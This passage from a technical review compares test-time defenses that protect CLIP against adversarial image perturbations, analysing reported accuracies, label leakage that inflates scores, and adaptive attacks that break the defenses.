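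They measured whether noise changes the label, while TTC measures how far noise moves the embedding. On the circle above, an attacked image at 31° changes its label if noise moves it by 2°, while a clean image at 10° can move by 15° and keep its label. An attacked image can therefore have a more stable embedding than a clean one even though its label changes more easily.

Random noise can undo an attack only if the attacked image is close to the boundary, so the type of attack matters. In the hedge defense experiments on an ordinary network, noise undid most attacks that stop just past the boundary, but not PGD. Xing and colleagues got a similar result with CLIP, where random noise of 4/255 raised average accuracy under PGD only from 2.70% to 3.86%.

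The strength of the noise matters even for PGD. Malik and colleagues increased it step by step and found that the embeddings of attacked images move less than those of clean ones under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. They saw the same reversal with Gaussian noise and with strong changes to colors and geometry. They suggest that an attack pushes the embedding into a small, isolated region that it leaves only when the noise is strong.

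Suppose the embedding of a clean image moves by 0.05 for each unit of noise. An attacked image sits on a plateau where its embedding stays constant for 2 units in each direction, then jumps by 1 at the edge. One unit of noise moves the clean embedding by 0.05 and does not move the attacked one. Five units move the clean embedding by 0.25 and the attacked one by 1.

Strong random noise alone is a surprisingly effective defense. When Malik and colleagues added noise of up to 48/255 to every image, average accuracy under 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 rose from 0.01% to 60.5%. TTC, which optimizes the movement, reached 69.7% on the same images, so random movement provides much of the same benefit.

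The last difference is that most networks in the hedge defense experiments had been adversarially trained. In two CLIP models trained this way, Malik and colleagues found no meaningful difference between clean and attacked images at any noise strength, so τ would be a poor trigger for such models.

One part of this explanation still needs to be tested directly, by measuring τ on CLIP for images that lie just past the boundary, such as those from FAB. If their embeddings move about as much as those of clean images, TTC would only add noise to them, although that noise might be enough to restore the label.

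### Results on 16 datasets

Xing and colleagues adapted the two older defenses to CLIP and gave both TTC's limit of 4/255. Their version of the anti-adversary layer takes two steps that increase the image's similarity to the closest caption, and hedge defense takes its usual 20 steps. They also tested TTE, which combines CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped versions of the image. The table shows averages over the 16 datasets.

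| Defense | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| Hedge defense | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| TTE | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% | 20.63% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% | 6.51% |

TTC has the highest robust accuracy in both columns, but the comparison with TeCoA is uneven. The attacker computed the images for TeCoA on the retrained network, which is TeCoA's whole defense, but computed those for TTC on undefended CLIP. TTE is a strong baseline given its simplicity, although its accuracy at 1/255 varied by about 4 points between runs.

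TTC's results also benefited from knowledge of the attack's size. It used two steps against the weaker attack and five against the stronger one, and five steps lowered its clean accuracy to 55.99%. Anyone deploying TTC would have to choose one setting in advance. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps when the attack is unknown.

The loss of clean accuracy varies widely between datasets. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps and to 34.00% with five. The published supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* attributes this to the unusually low τ values of clean ImageNet images, which cause TTC to counterattack many of them. On CIFAR-10, TTC and random noise had the same clean accuracy, 81.18%, which suggests that, because of the threshold, TTC counterattacked almost no clean images.

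Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 39.17% to 44.52% but cut clean accuracy to 47.75%. At a threshold of 0.1, robust accuracy was 18.14% and clean accuracy was 61.46%.

Hedge defense's small gain at 4/255 comes mostly from one dataset, PCAM, where CLIP classifies tissue samples by whether they contain cancer. CLIP's clean accuracy on this two-class task is 52%, about the same as guessing. Without PCAM, hedge defense's average at 4/255 falls from 1.19% to about 0.5%. This weakness is expected because this version of CLIP has had no adversarial training.

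The anti-adversary layer shouldn't correct labels if it only strengthens the current prediction. The adapted version can correct them because it raises the similarity with one caption without lowering the similarity with the others. For example, a step that raises the similarity with "dog" by 0.02 and with "cat" by 0.05 can change the label from "dog" to "cat". A fixed step can also overshoot, because CLIP's output changes sharply with small changes in its input.

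TTC helps less with models that are already adversarially trained. At 1/255, it raised TeCoA's average robust accuracy by 2.5 points and FARE's by 13.9. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the encoder far less sensitive to small changes in the image, so the counterattack can't move the embedding as far.

*Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) compared the same methods on 15 datasets at 4/255. It too found that the anti-adversary layer, hedge defense and TTE gave little robustness, and that TTC gave more.

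### Why another evaluation favors the anti-adversary layer

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for the anti-adversary layer under what looks like the same attack, 10-step PGD at 1/255. The table compares the two evaluations on CIFAR-10. The first column lists versions of CLIP's image encoder. ViT-B/32 is the coarsest of the three, since it divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and ViT-L/14 is the largest.

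| Encoder and evaluation | No defense | Anti-adversary layer | Hedge defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, Xing and colleagues | 0.74% | 12.39% | 17.22% |
| ViT-B/32, Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 0.6% | 41.8% | 4.2% |
| ViT-B/16, Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 0.5% | 63.5% | 11.8% |
| ViT-L/14, Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 1.1% | 78.5% | 40.5% |

Much of the gap comes from the encoder. In the second evaluation, switching from ViT-L/14 to ViT-B/32 lowers the anti-adversary layer's accuracy from 78.5% to 41.8%. Xing and colleagues don't name their encoder, but it was probably ViT-B/32, since *Diversifying Counterattacks* used that encoder and reports the same average clean accuracy for undefended CLIP, 61.51%.

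The remaining difference, 41.8% against 12.39%, probably comes from how far the defense was allowed to move the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran all defenses with their original settings. For the anti-adversary layer, these allow changes of up to 77/255 per pixel value, about nineteen times the 4/255 in the other evaluation. Strong random noise also restores many labels on CLIP, so changes this large may work largely by pushing the image out of the region where the attack left it.

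The results for hedge defense support this explanation. Its original limit of 8/255 is only twice the one that Xing and colleagues imposed, and its results did not rise in the same way. Hedge defense averaged 11.0% over all 16 datasets on ViT-B/32 in one evaluation and 13.81% in the other. Varying the limit for the anti-adversary layer on a single encoder would settle the question, but neither paper does this.

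The settings can reverse the ranking of TTC and the anti-adversary layer. On ViT-B/16, the anti-adversary layer averaged 34.4% over the 16 datasets and TTC averaged 24.5%. On ViT-B/32, TTC scored higher, with 30.9% against 23.7%.

The high scores fall sharply under a stronger attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran 50 steps of AutoAttack's targeted APGD on ViT-B/16 with a budget of 4/255. The anti-adversary layer's accuracy was 2.7% on general object datasets and at most 1.7% on the other groups. Hedge defense reached at most 0.1% and TTC at most 0.6%.

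This result for TTC conflicts with *Diversifying Counterattacks*, which reports that TTC averages 21.97% under AutoAttack with the same budget. The two papers used different encoders and different versions of the attack. TTC's settings may also have differed, because it needs more than its default of two steps against a budget of 4/255.

### Successors with a new direction or trigger

Directional Orthogonal Counterattack (DOC), the method in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, keeps TTC's objective but searches more widely. At each step it normalizes the gradient to a vector g of length 1, draws a random vector r⊥ of length 1 at right angles to g, and combines them:

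d = g + λ · r⊥

It then averages d with the directions from earlier steps and moves each pixel value by a fixed amount according to the sign of the result. Because the sign operation ignores size, the random part can reverse the movement of any pixel value whose gradient is close to zero, even though λ is only 0.05.

At 4/255, DOC's average robust accuracy was 31.02%, compared with 21.22% for TTC. At 1/255, the figures were 46.04% and 40.08%. With λ = 0, accuracy at 4/255 was already 27.25%, so the random component accounts for less than half of the improvement. Averaging the directions also raised accuracy, from 27.41% to 31.61% at the best setting.

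DOC changes the trigger too. It measures the average change in the embedding's direction over several noisy copies, and uses a smooth weight instead of a fixed cutoff:

w = sigmoid( γ · (threshold − measured change) )

The final perturbation is w times the counterattack plus (1 − w) times random noise. The paper describes a small change as a sign of a clean image, but under this formula such an image gets the strongest counterattack, as it does in TTC. The experiments probably used the formula as written, because raising the threshold improved robust accuracy and eventually lowered clean accuracy. Adding only the new trigger to TTC raised clean accuracy from 55.66% to 58.23% and robust accuracy by about 2 points.

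FPT-Noise, from Deng and colleagues, detects attacks by adding noise of 4/255 and of 32/255 to an image and measuring how much further the embedding moves with the stronger noise. A large difference indicates an attack, because attacked embeddings move little with the weaker noise but a lot with the stronger noise. The method also sets the strength of its starting noise for each image, weakens the counterattack for most images below the threshold, and finishes with TTE.

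Deng and colleagues report that FPT-Noise raised average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 0.07% to 56.86%. Part of this gain must come from TTE, which alone reached 33.28% under PGD in the comparison above.

Malik and colleagues use strong noise alone as the trigger. Their gate adds noise of up to 24/255 and starts the defense only if the embedding moves by a distance of more than 0.85. The check requires one extra forward pass. Replacing TTC's own trigger with the gate raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.6%. The gate left 90.34% of clean images untouched.

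These figures are somewhat favorable to the gate because Malik and colleagues chose the noise strength and the cutoff to maximize the average of clean and robust accuracy on the same eight datasets. But the gate also raised that average on ImageNet and four of its variants, from 56.1% to 66.2%.

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) criticizes TTC for measuring distance from an embedding that the attack has already corrupted. Its method, MAC, guides the counterattack with several altered views of the image and adapts it to how badly the attack has damaged the embedding. According to its supplement, MAC's robustness depends on the choice of views, and suitable alterations may be harder to find for medical or satellite images.

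*Backdoor as Probe* edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong response in a chosen direction. It flags images with this response, then applies two counterattack steps using TTC's objective and one step toward typical clean activations. Including the two counterattack steps raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 22.3% to 52.3%.

### An attacker who knows CLIP but not the defense

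In their main tests, Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does at test time. Malik and colleagues assume the same, so both groups use transfer attacks computed on undefended CLIP.

Malik and colleagues argue that this scenario is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know which defense a service has added. That is reasonable for an attacker who prepares images once and sends them to many services, but it is a weak test of the defense. Hedge defense also gained several points against transferred attacks and lost them when evaluators attacked it directly.

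Testing more attacks doesn't solve this problem if all of them are computed without the defense. Malik and colleagues also tested their gate with EOT-PGD, which averages gradients over random choices. But their protocol computes attacks on undefended CLIP, which makes no random choices. The small drop in the average of clean and robust accuracy, from 71.4% to 70.4%, is therefore little evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who averages over the noise in the gate and in TTC.

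### Adaptive attacks

Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC in their supplement but report no accuracy under it. The attacker maximizes the classification loss after the counterattack. Since the counterattack is itself an optimization, they replace it with a single step:

M(x) ≈ x + δ_0 + η · ∇‖E(x + δ_0) − E(x)‖, with the gradient taken with respect to δ_0

The attacker then runs PGD on the loss at M(x). Because M contains a gradient, this requires second derivatives. Omitting these terms had inflated CLIPure's results. Xing and colleagues write that the attack may break TTC, but they report no measurement. The published supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* repeats the description and has no measurement either.

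The proposed attack leaves out the threshold, which may be the easier target. If the attacker finds a misclassified image whose embedding moves by more than 20% under weak noise, TTC only adds noise, and noise alone gave an average accuracy of 3.86% under PGD. Against the gate of Malik and colleagues, the attacker would instead keep the embedding's movement under strong noise below the cutoff. Both attacks need only one more term in the loss, though the added constraint may leave fewer images that fool CLIP.

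Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on their own defense. The attacker adds a penalty to the classification loss to suppress the response that would flag the image. With the most effective penalty weight they tried, accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. A weight ten times as large made the attack weaker, leaving accuracy at 34.7%. The attack doesn't compute gradients through the correction step, so 27.2% is only an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy.

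*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* independently tested six recent test-time defenses for CLIP and found that they fail under basic adaptive attacks. It attributes the failure to a shared assumption that some measurement separates clean images from attacked ones and can be used to decide whether to change CLIP's prediction. TTC's τ, DOC's change in direction and the strong-noise gates are all such measurements. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD, targets the measurement without computing full gradients through the defense, and it markedly lowered the robustness of a range of defenses across 13 datasets.

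## Recovering the label from the traces of an attack on CLIP

TTC moves an image's embedding as far as it can, without any estimate of which direction leads to the correct label. Several newer defenses for CLIP estimate which way the attacker pushed the embedding and move it back. They change the embedding after the image encoder has computed it, so the correction isn't limited to what a small change to the pixels can achieve.

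### How ATAC reverses the push

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) relies on the fact that flipping or rotating an image weakens an attack but leaves the object recognizable. Each such change should therefore move an attacked image's embedding part of the way back toward the clean one, in roughly the same direction each time. A clean image has no attack to weaken, so the changes should move its embedding in scattered directions.

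1. Make five views of the incoming image x: a horizontal flip, and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions.
2. Compute the embedding of each view and subtract the embedding E(x) of the incoming image. The results are the drift vectors d_1, …, d_5.
3. Average them to get the mean drift d̄.
4. Measure how well the five drifts agree, as the average cosine similarity between each d_i and d̄.
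5. If this consistency is above 0.85, replace E(x) with E(x) + 7 · d̄. Otherwise keep E(x). Then compare the result with the captions as usual.

The printed formulas subtract in the opposite order, which would push the embedding away from the views and contradicts the paper's own description.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the caption for "cat" is at (1, 0) and the caption for "dog" at (0, 1), so the larger coordinate of an image's embedding decides its label. An attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that its embedding moved from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), and CLIP now labels it "dog".

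| View | Drift of the attacked image | Drift of the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | (0.05, −0.04) | (0.03, 0.04) |
| Rotation by 15° | (0.04, −0.06) | (−0.05, 0.04) |
| Rotation by −15° | (0.06, −0.05) | (−0.07, −0.02) |
| Rotation by 30° | (0.03, −0.05) | (0.02, −0.03) |
| Rotation by −30° | (0.07, −0.05) | (−0.03, 0.07) |
| Mean drift | (0.05, −0.05) | (−0.02, 0.02) |
| Consistency | 0.99 | 0.31 |

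The attacked image passes the threshold, and the correction moves it to (0.95, 0.45), where it is classified as a cat again. Averaging the five views would have moved it only to (0.65, 0.75), where it is still classified as a dog. The clean image does not pass the threshold, so it stays where it is. Without the threshold, ATAC would have moved it to (0.66, 0.74) and mislabeled it.

The real method behaves similarly. Su and Balogh found that any step size of at least 3 gave about the same accuracy, while a threshold of 0.7 or lower made clean accuracy collapse. In a test on five datasets, accuracy under attack was 76.63% when the views were the flip and rotations, but only 2.74% when they were changes of color. ATAC needs no gradients and takes 18 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 21 for TTC and 4 for CLIP alone.

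### Higher accuracy with an attack than without one

Su and Balogh tested ATAC on 13 datasets against 10-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. The attacker did not know about the defense and computed the attack on undefended CLIP. ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy. On the same images, TTC reached 19.74%, and R-TPT, which adjusts the captions for each image, reached 33.05%.

| Dataset | CLIP, clean images | ATAC, clean images | ATAC, attacked images |
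|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.88% | 82.87% | 96.11% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.59% | 37.28% | 66.57% |
| DTD (textures) | 40.64% | 38.46% | 76.06% |
| Country211 (photographs by country) | 15.25% | 16.45% | 65.55% |
| Average of all 13 | 62.57% | 60.20% | 80.94% |

ATAC was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones on all 13 datasets. On Country211, CLIP labels only 15.25% of images correctly without an attack. At least 50 percentage points of ATAC's accuracy on attacked images from that dataset must come from images that CLIP gets wrong even without an attack.

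The extra information comes from the attacker. In these experiments the attacker knows the true label y and raises the loss for it. Apart from a constant factor, and ignoring the fixed length of the embedding, the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding is

(p_1 t_1 + … + p_C t_C) − t_y

where t_k is the caption embedding of class k. The attack pushes the embedding away from the true class's caption, toward the captions that CLIP already favors. If CLIP is almost certain that a picture of a cat shows a dog, the direction is approximately t_dog − t_cat. Reversing it gives t_cat − t_dog, which points to the correct label even though CLIP never predicted it. The attacker can only move the embedding by changing pixels, so the real push follows this direction imperfectly.

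In the two-dimensional example, suppose another picture of a cat lies at (0.65, 0.76), where CLIP mislabels it as a dog even without an attack. An attacker who knows it shows a cat pushes it further from "cat", to (0.50, 0.87). If the views again drift by (0.05, −0.05) on average, ATAC moves the embedding to (0.85, 0.52) and returns "cat", so the picture gets the correct label because it was attacked.

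Two other groups measured this effect directly. One of them, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), built a defense on the same idea in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* and separately tested it on images that CLIP mislabels without an attack. After a PGD attack followed by the defense, CLIP labeled between 84.6% and 95.8% of these images correctly, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defense corrects CLIP's own errors. However, it can do so only if someone who knows the correct label attacks the image first.

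Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, call the effect label leakage and report a control experiment that establishes its cause. They applied a correction of this kind, which moves the embedding toward an average over noisy copies, to the images that CLIP mislabels. The correction fixed almost none of them without an attack. When they attacked the images first, it fixed tens of thousands, and about two thirds of all the mislabeled images at the most favorable settings.

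A score inflated in this way does not measure robust accuracy. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so a defended classifier's true robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, which for ATAC is 60.20% on average and 16.45% on Country211. On Country211, ATAC makes far more mistakes on the original photographs than on the attacked ones.

Leakage can also inflate a score without raising it above clean accuracy, which makes the inflation hard to notice. Malik, Aremu and colleagues rescored the defense of Brahma and Biswas at its published settings and found that leakage added 3.7 points at 1/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. They recommend attacking only the images that CLIP labels correctly and running the defense on the rest without attacking them.

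### Attacks that leak less

Su and Balogh suspected that ATAC was using information about the true label contained in the attack. They tested this on six datasets by varying how much the attack depends on that label. ATAC's clean accuracy on these datasets is about 58%.

| Attack on undefended CLIP | Accuracy of CLIP | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
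| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| PGD that only moves the embedding far away | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong label | 0.21% | 35.44% |

In the second row, measured accuracy rises as the budget grows from 4/255 to 127.5/255, because the larger push makes the direction easier to estimate. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 127.5/255. This row is therefore the clearest sign that the measured accuracy is not true robust accuracy.

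When the attack no longer pushes directly away from the true label, accuracy falls by more than half and no longer exceeds clean accuracy. ATAC still recovers over a third of the images. An attack toward a wrong label also has to move the image out of the region where it started, and reversing the attack can move it back. PGD that stops at the first wrong label is a less demanding test because it leaves images just past the decision boundary.

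ATAC scored lower against AutoAttack than against the simpler C&W attack on the same six datasets, 60.23% compared with 78.57%. This may be because AutoAttack by default skips images the model already mislabels, leaving no trace of their true label, rather than because it is better at defeating ATAC. The score is almost identical to CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.76%, as expected if ATAC restored nearly all of CLIP's correct predictions and gained nothing on the rest. The AutoAttack score is therefore a better guide than the 80.94% average to ATAC's accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

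Liu and colleagues removed the leak in another way, by computing the attack from the label that CLIP predicts for the clean image. If CLIP classifies the second cat as a dog, the attacker now pushes the image away from "dog", and reversing the push restores the wrong label. On six datasets, their defense had 66.8% accuracy under this attack, compared with 67.5% for undefended CLIP on clean images. Against an attacker who ignores the defense, it therefore recovered almost all of CLIP's clean accuracy but no longer exceeded it.

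### Directional bias with more views

Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), by Liu and colleagues, differs from ATAC mainly in the views it uses of each image. It makes 31 altered copies by cropping, compressing, blurring, adding noise and reducing the number of brightness levels, and keeps the 16 for which CLIP's prediction has the lowest entropy. It then computes the mean drift and its consistency as ATAC does. If the consistency is above 0.8, DBD moves the embedding by 2.5 times the mean drift. Otherwise, it uses the average of the 16 views, a mild correction that slightly helped on some clean images.

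With ViT-B/16, the largest of the three encoders tested, DBD averaged 93.8% accuracy on ten datasets under 100-step PGD at 4/255, and 67.8% on clean images. The attacker knew CLIP but not the defense, and used the true labels, so the 93.8% includes a large amount of label leakage.

Liu and colleagues found that the mean drift closely matches the direction from the attacked embedding to the clean one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 on five datasets. The defense must also move past the average of the views. Stopping there gave 34.8% accuracy under attack, averaged over 15 datasets and three attack settings, while going 2.5 times as far gave 92.1%.

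### A correction sized for each image

ATAC and DBD multiply the mean drift by a fixed number. ReACT-CLIP instead sets the strength of the correction for each image, because the defender does not know how large the attack was. It builds on AOM. AOM uses noisy copies of the attacked image as anchors to find the direction toward cleaner embeddings (Fu and Zhang, 2026, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*).

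ReACT-CLIP first adds weak noise and stronger noise to the image, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05, and measures how far the embedding moves each time. The relative increase is

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

r tends to grow with attack strength because attacked embeddings show false stability only under weak noise. The method then makes ten noisy copies with a standard deviation of 0.03 + 0.042 · r, averages their embeddings, and moves the original embedding toward that average by twice the distance between them. If the embedding moves by 0.10 and 0.15, r is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.051. If it moves by 0.10 and 0.40, r is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.156, which usually leads to a larger correction.

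A separate check determines whether to apply the correction. ReACT-CLIP slightly alters the image, measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change, and adds this change to r. It applies the correction only if the sum is at least 0.7. Of the clean images that CLIP labels correctly, this check left 95.4% untouched, compared with 74.2% for a check based on r alone.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP labels correctly, so the leak does not affect their results. They still assumed that the attacker does not know about the defense. On 12 datasets, the defense had an accuracy of 61.04% under 10-step PGD at 4/255 and 59.83% at 16/255, compared with 65.38% on clean images. The accuracy of AOM, which uses the same noise level for every image, fell from 49.62% to 13.33% over the same range.

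The lowest accuracy was 58.47%, at the smallest budget of 1/255, because weak attacks are the hardest to tell from clean images. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also choose a change of 1/255, so 58.47% is an upper bound on robust accuracy at all the larger budgets. Accuracy appears stable across budgets because the defense can easily detect large attacks when the attacker makes no effort to hide them.

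### Choosing among a few directions

*T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses the views to find a small set of possible directions, then uses the entropy of CLIP's predictions to choose between them. It makes 63 altered views and subtracts the incoming image's embedding from each of theirs. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which these differences vary most, and T-VSS keeps enough of them to account for 90% of the differences' total squared length. On ViT-B/16, it kept an average of 12.8 directions for clean images and only 1.8 for attacked ones, which is further evidence that an attack makes the views drift together.

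T-VSS then looks for one shift Δ, built from these directions and shared by all views, that lowers

Σ w_i · H( p(E(x_i) + Δ) ), with the sum over all 64 views

H is the entropy of the prediction, and the weight w_i is larger for views whose embeddings resemble those of other views. After a single gradient step, T-VSS averages the predictions for the shifted views, using the same weights. Like Dent, it rewards confident predictions, whether or not they are correct. Rewarding confidence is useful here because the shift is restricted to a few directions. With random directions in place of the computed ones, accuracy under attack on ViT-B/16 was 38.2% instead of 45.8%.

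The 45.8% is the average over eight datasets at 4/255, again with an attacker who knows CLIP but not the defense. Clean accuracy was 60.4%. Much of the protection comes from the views alone, since averaging them with the same weights but no shift gave 38.4%. T-VSS scores far below DBD on ordinary CLIP. With the ViT-B/32 encoder on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, T-VSS reached 76.6% and DBD reached 98.8%. With an encoder adversarially trained using TeCoA, the scores were much closer, at 62.4% for T-VSS and 60.9% for DBD. Jang and colleagues did not readjust DBD's threshold for the new encoder, which may have disadvantaged it.

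### Purifying the embedding

CLIPure moves an image's embedding toward values that are more likely for clean images, without looking for the attacker's direction. This applies the idea behind score-based purification to the embedding instead of the pixels. One version estimates the likelihood with a diffusion model, the other with cosine similarities. *CLIPure* (2025) reports 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, up from 59.6% for the best earlier method. It describes the attack as adaptive, and the attack did take the defense into account, but it left out the second-order terms, which *TARO* later showed to be decisive on CIFAR-10.

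### Attackers who know about the correction

Three of the groups also attacked their own defenses with full knowledge of them. Su and Balogh designed two attacks on ATAC, replacing its threshold with a steep but smooth function so that gradients could pass through. The "lure" attack keeps the five drifts consistent so that ATAC applies its correction, and it maximizes the loss after that correction. The "avoid" attack maximizes the loss of undefended CLIP while making the drifts inconsistent, so that ATAC applies no correction.

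They ran similar attacks on TTC, including the one that Xing and colleagues had proposed without reporting a result. The table shows the most effective attack on each defense. All attacks have a budget of 4/255.

| Defense | Test images | Attack on undefended CLIP | Attack on the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | Six datasets | 76.67% | 7.21% |
| TTC | The same six datasets | 16.46% | 1.28% |
| DBD | Caltech101 | 99.4% | 1.29% |
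| T-VSS | Flower102 | 50.6% | 4.0% |
| T-VSS | DTD | 37.4% | 7.2% |

Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining accuracy as nontrivial. It is higher than TTC's, but in this test they limited TTC's counterattack to 2/255 instead of 4/255. The lure attack ran for only ten steps, so a longer one might find more errors. The ten-step attack took 0.65 seconds per image, which is unlikely to deter an attacker.

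The avoid attack left ATAC with 24.25% accuracy. Su and Balogh explain that the attack's two aims conflict, because pushing the embedding away from the true label makes the drifts consistent. They suspect that the lure attack works better because it finds changes that still work after the image is flipped or rotated.

These defenses protect better against attacks with smaller budgets. At 1/255, with an older type of encoder, ResNet-50, DBD kept 50.79% accuracy on Caltech101, and T-VSS kept 40.1% on Flower102 and 26.7% on DTD. Jang and colleagues estimated each gradient from one random set of views, and averaging over several would probably have made their attack stronger.

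Liu and colleagues argue that their adaptive attack is still detectable. It turned the estimated direction away from the true class, but the drifts remained consistent enough to exceed DBD's threshold for about 81% of the images. However, this attack was not designed to lower that consistency, unlike the avoid attack on ATAC, which reduced accuracy by more than 50 points.
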